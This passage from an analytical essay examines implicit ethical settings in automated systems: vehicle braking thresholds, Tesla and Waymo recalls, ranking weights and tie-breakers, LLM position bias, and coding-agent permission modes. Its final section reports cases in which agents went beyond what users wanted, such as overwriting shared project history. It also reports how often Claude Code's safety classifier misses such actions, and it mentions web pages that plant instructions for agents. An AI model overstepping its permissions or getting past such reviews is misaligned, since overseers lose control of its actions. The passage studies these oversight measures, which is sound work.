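Uber later removed the delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed the car to brake hard to soften an impact. It also kept Volvo's system on and changed the software to account for jaywalkers and to remember where an object had been. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognized Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash. Recognizing her earlier would have helped more than any change to the braking limits, because even moderate braking would then have been enough.

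### The cost of braking for nothing

Uber reported that false alarms didn't increase after it removed the delay. But its tests at the time were on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about faster roads, where needless braking is more dangerous.

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't report how many of the test cars had braked needlessly, and some may have been waiting in traffic. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints about sudden, unexpected braking.

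Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, describes a Model 3 that was stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, with its driver assistance engaged, when another vehicle hit it from behind. A similar crash had killed a driver in Florida weeks earlier. We cannot attribute these deaths to false braking without knowing why the cars had stopped, but they do show how dangerous it is to stop in a fast lane.

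The threshold rule can account for the risk of rear-end crashes. In a hypothetical example, a car on a city street causes a rear-end crash in 1 of every 100 needless emergency stops, and the average rear-end crash is one fiftieth as bad as a pedestrian's death. A needless stop then does, on average, 0.0002 times as much harm as a death. If failing to brake for a pedestrian carries a 40 percent risk of death, the threshold is 0.0002/(0.0002 + 0.4), or about 0.05 percent, so the car should brake even if there is only a 1 in 2,000 chance that someone is there.

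Now suppose a truck is following closely at freeway speed, a needless stop causes a crash in 1 of 10 cases, and the average crash is one fifth as bad as a death. If the risk to the pedestrian stays the same, the threshold rises to almost 5 percent, about 100 times as high as on the city street. A car with rear sensors could take this into account, but not if it uses a single threshold for all roads.

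With the two thresholds, the car also brakes either fully or not at all, but it could brake moderately while it checks whether the danger is real. If Uber's car had braked at 3 m/s² during the one-second delay and then as hard as possible, it would have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph instead of 36. The car would have braked for false alarms more often, but less sharply. Uber's delay avoided needless braking, but it used up much of the distance the car needed for braking if the danger was real.

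### Tesla's rolling stops and driving profiles

In October 2020, Tesla gave some of its cars a function that let them pass a stop sign without stopping. The cars were running a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, which a human has to supervise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions that had to hold before a car would make a "rolling stop":

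1. The function was on in the car's driving-profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an intersection where every road has a stop sign.
3. It was moving at less than 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was good enough.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

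Tesla designed this function deliberately. Its engineers had considered when rolling through a stop sign would be dangerous and limited the function accordingly. After meeting with NHTSA twice in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function with a software update. By then it had been in use for about 15 months, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries it had caused.

In the function's defense, many human drivers also roll through empty intersections, and a full stop may surprise the driver behind. But the fifth condition depends on what the car detects. If the software fails to recognize someone, as Uber's did, the car treats the intersection as empty and rolls through. A full stop gives the car more time to detect the person. A collision at 5.6 mph would probably not kill a healthy adult, but it could seriously injure a frail one. The owner who switched the function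 on saved a few seconds, but part of the added risk fell on people who had no say in that choice.

Tesla's driving profiles already let owners choose how much risk their car takes, though philosophers disagree about whether owners should choose their car's ethical settings. When the recall began, the profiles ranged from "Chill" to "Assertive", and the description of "Assertive" mentioned rolling stops. In October 2025, Tesla added a profile called "Mad Max". According to the release notes, it drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing "Hurry" profile. NHTSA responded that it was seeking more information from Tesla and that the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for driving.

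That same month, NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, partly because cars had run red lights and entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic (Sina, *288万辆特斯拉被调查*, 2026). On October 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a case to decide whether a petition justifies a full investigation (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos.

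American regulators don't approve driving profiles in advance. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA intervenes when it suspects a defect. Its cases against Tesla concern particular kinds of illegal driving, so a profile that is aggressive but mostly legal may never face a challenge.

Even a small increase in speed can matter. A car that brakes from 25 mph is still moving at 15 mph at the point where it would have stopped if it had braked equally hard from 20 mph. NHTSA's reply that the driver is responsible has some merit when an owner has picked a fast profile and can overrule the car. It doesn't apply to a robotaxi whose passenger can't control its speed, so the company that sets the speed should answer for it.

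### Waymo and the school buses

In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars broke a different traffic law that protects children. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on its side. The Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus, then drove on while the signals were still active.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo had designed the cars not to block "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. The rule caused no such problem until a software release of August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Stopped cars then sometimes calculated that they were in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road. The recall covered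 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The public record shows that Waymo chose the rule against blocking buses, which is sensible because a robotaxi shouldn't hold up a bus full of children. The rule's activation beside a stopped school bus was an error, since Waymo never intended the cars to drive on. The remedy addressed the faulty prediction, but it also stopped the cars from putting getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped. The earlier software had therefore given the less important rule priority, and the recall report doesn't mention anyone approving that order. The order looks like an implicit ethical decision that became dangerous only when a change elsewhere in the software exposed it.

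Waymo finished updating the cars on November 17. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. The district had documented 19 incidents in all when NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked Waymo, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether it would stop running its cars when children were traveling to and from school, as the district had requested.

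Waymo declined to pause its service at school times. A fleet's operating hours are also a setting, and this was the clearest deliberate choice in the case. Waymo argued that its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do, and that it had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. If that figure is right, replacing robotaxis with ordinary cars for a few hours a day could have increased the overall danger to pedestrians. But a good average record is weak evidence about a specific fault that the company had only just tried to fix. The pause would have been brief, and Waymo could have ended it once the fix was shown to work.

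The fix was not enough. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly on January 12, 2026, for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, which gives Waymo's comparison with human drivers some support. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

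The assistant made the mistake, but Waymo's design determined how much harm one wrong answer could do. Waymo could have required a second person to confirm the answer, or kept the car in place until its own cameras showed the stop arm folded away. Either rule would sometimes hold up traffic behind a car that had misread an ordinary bus, but that delay is minor compared with the danger to a child crossing the road.

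Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has since begun to examine whether the recall fixed the defect. Most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars. NHTSA has not yet established the causes, so it isn't clear how many incidents involved the original fault, a human assistant or something else.

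Two other Waymo recalls from 2026 concern how a car responds to competing dangers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they either failed to recognize the zone or wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, so a developer has to decide which danger comes first. A team listing a car's settings should therefore include both its numerical limits and the order in which its rules override one another.

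### How much distance to keep

Automated cars can avoid many emergencies by leaving enough room. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules are meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash, as long as other road users behave within stated assumptions.

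One of the rules gives the smallest safe distance behind another car. It assumes the worst case, in which the car in front brakes hard and the car behind is still accelerating when this happens:

*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*B*)

Here *v*₁ is the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ the speed of the front car. The rear car takes *t* seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to *a* during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

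Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second, about 45 mph. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car's developer assumes the rear car will brake at 4 m/s², the formula gives 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 meters. If the developer assumes 6 m/s², the braking distance falls from 55.1 to 36.75 meters, and the required gap is 22 meters.

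Both gaps are safe under their own assumptions, but they affect other people differently. With the 40-meter gap, the car can always brake gently, which protects the driver behind. But other drivers will often cut into the space, and fewer cars fit on the road. If every car were 5 meters long and kept the larger gap, a lane would carry about 1,600 cars an hour, compared with about 2,700 at the smaller gap. With the 22-meter gap, the car takes up less of the road but will sometimes have to brake hard, which passes some of the danger to the driver behind.

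The developer also has to assume how hard the car in front can brake. If the developer assumes that neither car will brake harder than 6 m/s², the required gap shrinks to about 14 meters. A front car that brakes at 8 m/s² could then cause a collision even though the rear car followed the formula. The formula also doesn't protect a person the sensors have misclassified, as in Tempe.

IEEE 2846, a technical standard published in 2022, specifies which assumptions about other road users a developer has to consider in various situations, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It doesn't set the values, so two companies can both follow the standard while their cars keep very different distances from the car ahead. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions, so it doesn't cover a car that follows too closely because its developers designed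 it to.

The US rule on automatic emergency braking sets firmer limits. As NHTSA adopted it in 2024, it requires new cars and light trucks to have these systems from September 2029. The systems must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The rule also tests for false alarms by having the car drive over a steel plate in the road and pass between two parked cars. The system must not add braking of 0.25 times the acceleration of gravity or more in either test.

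The main US trade association for carmakers objected that cars would have to brake earlier than the drivers behind them expect, which would cause rear-end crashes. The two false-alarm tests only partly address this objection, because a system can pass both and still brake needlessly for a shadow or an overpass. The rule sets no limit on how often that may happen in ordinary traffic, and no general limit on jerk. Its pedestrian tests don't include anyone pushing a bicycle, as Herzberg was. A city that wants to know how an automated car will behave in these situations still has to ask the company that built it.

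## Choosing ranking weights and tie-breakers

A threshold applies to each case separately, so a hospital can lower it and flag more patients without taking anyone off the list. In a ranking, one person can move up only if someone else moves down. The details of a ranking are therefore worth checking when places are scarce, as with job interviews, or when people rarely look past the first few results.

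Suppose an employer's software ranks job applicants in five steps:

1. It collects *signals*, which are the facts it will compare. Here they are a skills test, work experience and a writing sample, each scored from 0 to 10.
2. It multiplies each signal by a *weight*: 0.5 for the test, 0.3 for experience and 0.2 for the writing sample.
3. It adds the results to get a total score.
4. It sorts the applicants from the highest total to the lowest.
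5. It applies a tie-breaker to applicants with equal totals.

Ana scores 8 for the test, 6 for experience and 7 for writing, which gives a weighted total of 4.0 + 1.8 + 1.4 = 7.2. Ben scores 7, 9 and 5, which gives 3.5 + 2.7 + 1.0, also 7.2. If the employer moves 0.1 of the weight from experience to the test, Ana leads by 7.4 to 7.0. If it moves 0.1 the other way, Ben leads by the same margin.

A signal can have a large weight and still have little influence on the ranking. If an employer weights a test at 0.5 and experience at 0.3, and everyone scores 7 or 8 on the test while experience scores range from 0 to 10, the test can separate two applicants by at most 0.5 points and experience by as much as 3. Experience then largely determines the ranking, despite its smaller weight.

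### Facebook's five points for a reaction

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions, including "love" and "angry", to its Like button. The next year it began to count each reaction as five likes when ranking posts. Facebook theorized that posts with many reactions kept people more engaged. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus's Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021) reconstructs what followed, based on documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed.

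In a simplified example, one post has 100 likes, and another has 10 likes and 30 angry reactions. If a like counts for one point and an angry reaction for five, the second post ranks higher, by 160 points to 100. It would rank lower if an angry reaction counted for less than three points.

A Facebook employee warned that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to four likes in 2018. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes in early 2020, and that of the angry reaction to zero that September.

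According to the documents, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence after the last cut and were as active as before. If so, Facebook had kept the higher weights for three years to protect engagement that didn't depend on them. A sensitivity test in 2017 might have revealed this.

The documents in the Post's account mention a warning, but no comparison of the benefit to Facebook with the harm to users before the launch. On that evidence, choosing the original weight was an implicit ethical decision. Cutting the weight to zero was also a value judgment, because people react angrily to accurate reports of corruption or abuse, and those posts lost points along with the misinformation.

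### What X's published code leaves out

Outsiders learned Facebook's weights from leaked documents, while X has published some of its ranking code. In 2023, when it was still called Twitter, the company released a formula that estimated how likely a user was to respond to a post in various ways, multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply that the post's author then engaged with had 75, and a report to the moderators had about −369, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

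These weights let readers calculate that a 20 percent chance of a like added 0.1 points, while a 1 in 1,000 chance that the user would report the post subtracted about 0.37. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* approved of the heavy weight on negative feedback because it let users improve their own feeds. It also warned that the table would soon be out of date, since platforms often adjust their weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research center at New York University, noted that the release left out important parameters and the models themselves.

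In January 2026 X published the code of a new ranking system. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* (2026) explains that the system replaced hand-written rules with a version of Grok, the language model built by X's sister company xAI. X's notes on the code still describe a weighted sum, in which likes and replies raise a post's score and blocks, mutes and reports lower it, but they don't give the weights.

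X published an update to its open-source algorithm on May 15, 2026, in which the ranking model is called Phoenix, according to Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again* (2026). An analysis that relied partly on language models, *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), found that the release included a small demonstration model but not the learned values of the model X runs. Readers can therefore follow the stages a post goes through but can't calculate where it will rank.

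This also makes accusations of bias hard to check. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that X's preference for right-wing content has moved from the source code into the model, because the model learned to promote posts that attract reactions and populists attract a disproportionate share of reactions. This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it from a release that omits the model.

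Elon Musk promised to release new code every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In May, however, the repository's public history had only two entries, too few to trace a series of changes. Even complete code would not explain why X chose a weight. Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2023) argue in *Mapping Value(s) in AI* that the reasons behind the design of recommendation systems would still need explaining even if the code and the trained model were available. EU law requires platforms to disclose their main ranking parameters, but a platform can do so and still leave those reasons out.

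### Where ties come from and who wins them

Ana and Ben tied because their scores were whole numbers. Rounding produces more ties, since 7.16 and 7.24 both become 7.2. Coarse scales do too. If a language model rates 300 résumés from 1 to 10 in whole numbers, at least 30 must get the same score. Missing data also produces more ties when the software gives everyone without a test result the same substitute value, such as zero or the average.

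An engineer can avoid most ties by keeping more decimal places, but this doesn't make the ranking more accurate. If two people marking the same writing sample typically differ by half a point, a gap of 0.02 between two applicants' totals is meaningless. The software will still rank one above the other, and anyone who sees only the order won't know how close they were.

When scores are equal, the order depends on the software's defaults. Python's standard sorting function keeps tied items in the order it received them, so if the input file lists applications by arrival, the earliest applicant wins the tie. Sorting by identification number usually has the same result, because most systems assign numbers in sequence. The database PostgreSQL does not guarantee any order for tied rows, so the winner can change from one search to the next.

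The PostgreSQL database treats a missing value as higher than any other. Unless the programmer specifies otherwise, a list sorted from the highest score down starts with the people who have no score. The MySQL database puts them at the bottom. An employer that switched from one database to the other could move every applicant without a score from one end of the list to the other.

### Sixty applicants for twenty interviews

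Suppose an employer can interview 50 applicants. Thirty are clearly ahead, and 60 tie for the other 20 places. Forty of the tied applicants applied early, and the other 20 applied shortly before the deadline.

| Tie-breaker | Places for the 40 early applicants | Places for the 20 late applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest first | 20 | 0 |
| Latest first | 0 | 20 |
| Lottery, on average | 13.3 | 6.7 |

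A lottery gives each of the 60 a one-in-three chance, so the late group gets 6 or 7 places on average, and between 4 and 10 in about 96 percent of draws. It would get none in only about 1 draw in 30,000, whereas sorting by earliest arrival always gives it none. Reversing the sort, as many inboxes do to show new messages first, gives it all 20 places.

Putting the earliest applicants first rewards promptness, is easy for anyone to check, and lets the employer start interviewing before the deadline. But it is fair only if the advertisement said that applying early would help. If it gave only a deadline, the later applicants did everything the employer asked. They may also have had less chance to apply early, for example because they heard about the job from an employment office while others heard from friends at the company.

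If early applicants won only because the input file happened to list applicants in order of arrival, nobody chose that outcome. It is still an implicit ethical decision, but it doesn't appear in any list of settings.

### Grading in alphabetical order

Order can matter even when there are enough places for everyone. Canvas, a system that many American universities use for coursework, shows student work to graders alphabetically by surname. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) examines whether this affects grades, using records from a large public university between 2014 and 2022. It compares work at different positions in each grader's queue, controlling for students' earlier grades and backgrounds.

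Work graded 51st to 60th scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than work graded in the first ten. The drop was slightly larger, at 0.26, when graders worked in a roughly random order, so surnames don't explain it. Comments also became more negative later in the queue. Students whose work was graded late asked for regrading more often than students with the same scores whose work was graded earlier, which suggests that grading quality had fallen.

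With paper assignments, a different student might be at the bottom of the pile each week. Alphabetical order makes it the same students every time: the average position was 8 for surnames beginning with A and 40 for those beginning with Z. Compared with random order, alphabetical grading raised scores by about 0.016 standard deviations for surnames from A to E and lowered them by about 0.017 for U to Z. (The paper's text gives figures about ten times as large, but its regression table and graph both support the smaller ones.)

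The surname effect is much smaller than the drop within a queue, mainly because most queues are short. Only 3 percent of the work by students with surnames from U to Z was in positions 51 to 60. According to KQED's *How the First Letter of Your Last Name Can Affect Your Grades*, a later draft put the grade gap between the two ends of the alphabet at 0.6 points out of 100. That will rarely change the grade for one assignment, but it always favors the same students and could occasionally decide a final grade.

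The advantage reversed for the few graders who worked from Z to A, which is the best evidence that the order itself causes the gap. However, the study covers only one university, and graders chose their own order rather than having it assigned.

Instructure added a random-order option to Canvas in May 2024 after seeing a draft of the study, but its guide *How do I sort the student list in SpeedGrader?* confirms that it kept alphabetical order as the default. The new option will probably help few students unless universities promote it, because graders could already sort by submission time and did so for less than 0.5 percent of the work.

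Random order also doesn't make the 55th grade more accurate. It only spreads the disadvantage among students, so a university that wants better grading needs shorter queues as well. Adding a fixed bonus to late work could make matters worse. In an experiment in Wang and Pananjady's *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 people rated five items in every possible order. The two weakest items scored better when they came early, while the strongest scored better when it came late. A fixed bonus would therefore give the strongest item points for a position that had already helped it.

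### Language models and the first candidate

Language models, like tired graders, are influenced by the order in which they see options. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two résumés for the same profession, and asked which candidate was more qualified. Across 70 professions and 30,690 usable decisions, the models chose the first candidate 63.5 percent of the time. Twenty-one of the models favored the first candidate, and one favored the second.

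Reversing the order of every pair of candidates would change which one such models chose for the job at least 27 percent of the time (the difference between 63.5 and 36.5).

The résumés were artificial and deliberately similar in quality, so the models were mostly choosing between nearly equal candidates. Order probably matters less when one candidate is much better, but the final choice in real hiring is often between similar people. In a follow-up for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, Rozado (2026) again found that most models preferred the first person listed when being selected was an advantage.

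Reversing the list wouldn't reliably correct a model's position bias. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that models favored the first option when all the options were strong and later ones when quality was lower. With three options, the models also favored the middle one.

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models lists of 5 to 160 options, each with one correct option. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models favored early options more. Asking a model to reason step by step raised its accuracy, but most of the bias toward early options remained.

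Two other methods worked better. One repeats the question with the options in different orders and combines the answers. The other divides the options into small groups, picks a winner from each and then compares the winners. With 160 options, each method improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points. These tests used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on general knowledge and medical records, so an employer would have to check whether the methods work for résumés. Both also need more computation, because the model has to answer several times.

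*Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation and uses the bias instead of removing it. Before the language model sees the list, a simpler program puts the résumés whose wording best matches the job posting first. This helps if the simpler program's ranking is right. But a qualified applicant who describes the same skills in different words starts near the back, where the language model is less likely to pick them.

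### Agents that buy from whoever answers first

When AI agents shop for people, the order of offers depends partly on who replies fastest. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market to study this (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). Agents acting for customers looked for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with agents acting for businesses, and paid for one of the offers they received. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

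The researchers tested the effect of position by changing only where three identical businesses appeared in the search results. The leading models chose all three about equally often. The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Depending on the model and the type of business, agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 when it hired contractors.

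Taking the first of several equally good offers doesn't hurt the customer and may save time. But it makes speed the tie-breaker between businesses, so a small restaurant with slow software would lose to an equally good chain with faster software. Customers can also miss a better offer that arrives later. When the researchers gave agents more search results, customers often ended up worse off, and the researchers suspect this was partly because the agents tended to accept early offers.

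The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study didn't test a remedy. A market operator could try collecting offers for a fixed time, such as 30 seconds, and delivering them together in random order. This would remove the advantage of answering in one second instead of ten. The agent might still favor the first offer without comparing them all properly, but that offer would come from a random business instead of the fastest.

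### Four ways to break a tie

Cities that let families choose schools regularly have to break ties among thousands of children with equal priority, so economists have studied the drawbacks of different tie-breaking rules.

**A lottery** gives everyone in the tie the same chance, but its design can affect how many people get their first choice. *Strategy-Proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, 2009) used families' actual choices to simulate two lotteries for New York's high schools. About 32,000 children got their first choice when each child's random number applied at every school, compared with about 30,000 when each school held its own draw. But with a single number, a child who draws a bad one is at a disadvantage in ties at every school.

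When each school holds its own lottery, two children can each end up with a place at the school the other prefers. This happened in Amsterdam in 2015, and some parents sued for the right to swap and lost. The next year, the city switched to giving each child a single lottery number for all schools. In *What's the Matter with Tie-Breaking?*, Erdil and Ergin (2008) explain the general problem, which is that the system treats a lottery's arbitrary ranking as a real priority and may block exchanges that would make some children better off and none worse off.

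Employers have more reason than schools to hold separate draws, because an applicant can attend several interviews but a child can attend only one school. Suppose someone ties in five hiring rounds, with a one-in-three chance of an interview each time. With a new draw for each round, the probability of missing all five interviews is (2/3)⁵, or about 13 percent. If the employer instead used permanent random numbers or alphabetical order, and the same people tied every time, two thirds of them would never get an interview.

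An employer that breaks ties by lottery should fix the list of tied applicants before the draw, draw only once and keep the random numbers. Otherwise a manager could repeat the draw until a favorite won. The employer also has to decide how close two scores must be to count as tied. If that margin is too wide, the lottery will discard real differences in ability.

**Rotation** gives each person or group a turn at the top. For statewide elections, California draws a random alphabet to order the candidates, then moves the top name to the bottom in each successive Assembly district. A university could start grading at a different letter each week. Over a few rounds, rotation spreads the advantage more evenly than a lottery, but it doesn't help someone who applies for a job only once. People may also time their applications to benefit if they can predict whose turn comes next.

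**A stated secondary criterion**, such as a second work sample, is the best choice when it measures something relevant. Assessing it takes time, and people with money may buy an advantage. Many school systems, for example, favor children who live nearby. In *Do Better Schools Matter?* (1999), Sandra Black compared houses on opposite sides of school attendance boundaries near Boston and found that parents paid about 2.5 percent more for a house when the school's test scores were 5 percent higher.

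A published criterion may also fail to do what people expect. Boston gave children who lived within walking distance priority for half of each school's seats, and both sides of a long public debate assumed that this rule mattered. *Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) showed that it had almost no effect, because the software filled those seats first. The local children with the best lottery numbers took them, so the remaining local children had poor numbers when they competed for the other half.

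**Showing the tie** means telling the recruiter that the software can't separate these applicants. This is the most honest option, and the recruiter may notice something the score missed. But reading 60 applications at ten minutes each takes ten hours, and the recruiter may become stricter over that time, as the graders did. The screen also has to list someone first, so the software should shuffle the tied applicants separately for each recruiter.

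For the 20 interviews, a lottery is the best default unless the employer has a relevant second criterion and time to assess it. The employer might also reconsider the limit of 50. Calling each of the 60 tied applicants for 15 minutes would take 15 hours and give them all a chance to speak.

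## Choosing what an agent may do without asking

In Microsoft's simulated market, agents chose a restaurant or a builder and paid without a person confirming the purchase. When an agent has a real bank card, mailbox or database, someone has to choose its *permission mode*, the setting that determines which actions it may take alone. People with too strict a setting must keep answering prompts or switch them off, while too loose a setting may let the agent delete or send something that nobody can get back.

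Most of the evidence comes from coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. Both companies have published the reasons for their permission modes, along with some error rates.

### Four settings in one mode

A permission mode combines settings that a deployer can choose separately:

- what the agent can reach, such as files, the internet and the user's accounts
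- which actions need approval
- who gives the approval, which can be a person or another program
- what happens when nobody answers

A company could let an agent work without approval on a computer that holds only copies, but require approval for nearly everything on its live systems.

Coding agents often run commands in a *sandbox*, where the operating system limits what those commands can reach. A command to change a file outside the sandbox fails, even if the model has misunderstood the task or a malicious web page has misled it.

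| Setting | Codex default, May 2026 | Claude Code default on several paid plans since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What commands can reach | They can change files only in the project and temporary folders, and have no network access | No sandbox unless the user turns it on |
| What needs approval | Changing files elsewhere, using the network | Most shell commands, web requests, and file changes outside the project |
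| Who approves | The user | A classifier |
| What happens without an answer | The action waits | After repeated blocks, the user has to approve actions; if there is no way to ask, the program stops |

The Codex column is based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), OpenAI retired a stricter option, the "untrusted" policy, in August. Under that policy, Codex asked before every command that changed something, even inside the sandbox. The sandbox was still in use in November, when Bolin (2026) described how users can adjust its limits in *Inside the Codex sandbox*.

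The Claude Code column combines two Anthropic documents from 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August). According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the optional sandbox covers only shell commands (the text commands an agent gives to the operating system). The agent's file-editing tools and its connections to other services run outside the sandbox.

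Changing one default can create risks through other settings. A Codex user who turns on network access to download a single library lets commands reach any public website, because the filter that restricts them to listed sites is a separate setting that is off by default. Choosing full access also switches web search from stored copies of pages to live ones, which are more likely to contain instructions planted by an attacker.

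The default for unanswered approval requests matters most when an agent runs overnight. *Permission modes*, from the data software company Snowflake, advises leaving ordinary approvals on for scheduled tasks, because a task that stalls at a prompt is safer than an agent that continues unchecked. In OpenAI's Codex, an action doesn't run if the automatic reviewer takes too long, and the agent receives a message that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. An agent that treated silence as consent would make a similar mistake to Michigan's MiDAS, which treated silence as proof of fraud.

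Stalling can do harm too. If an agent has removed a clinic's old booking page and is waiting for permission to publish the new one, patients can't book until someone approves it. The clinic could avoid this by having the agent request every approval it needs before it changes anything. Snowflake suggests running a new task once while someone is there to approve the tools it needs, so that later runs proceed without prompts. That prevents stalls, but the approval also covers runs that nobody watches.

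### Why people stop reading the prompts

Having an agent ask for permission by default protects people only if they read the question. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts, and by August the figure was 97 percent. The company attributes this to *approval fatigue*, in which people see so many prompts about routine commands that they start clicking "approve" without paying attention.

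A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users approve actions without much thought. If only 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. They probably think harder about plans, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

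Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, almost half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because the finished code doesn't show which private files the agent read or what it sent elsewhere.

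### How automatic review became Claude Code's default

In March 2026, Claude Code still asked before running commands or changing files unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic introduced *auto mode* as an option in which a classifier replaces most of these prompts. An action goes through up to four steps:

1. Reading and searching files needs no review.
2. Edits inside the project also go ahead, because the user can check them later with version control, a system that records each change.
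3. Other actions go to a fast check that blocks anything suspicious. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence it.
4. A slower check reasons about whatever the fast one flagged and makes the final decision. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

Anthropic tested the checks on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents. The fast check alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and adding the slower one cut this to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the slower check raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent.

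Suppose 10 of every 10,000 reviewed actions are dangerous. Adding the slower check then prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. By the threshold rule, this is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. False alarms do more harm than the single retry each usually causes. Without the slower check, a session would reach its limit of 20 blocks after about 235 reviewed actions, and the user would be back to approving prompts. Counting only the retries might make the fast check alone seem better, because losing a database is far worse than 780 retries.

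The 17 percent figure is also uncertain, because it represents only about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

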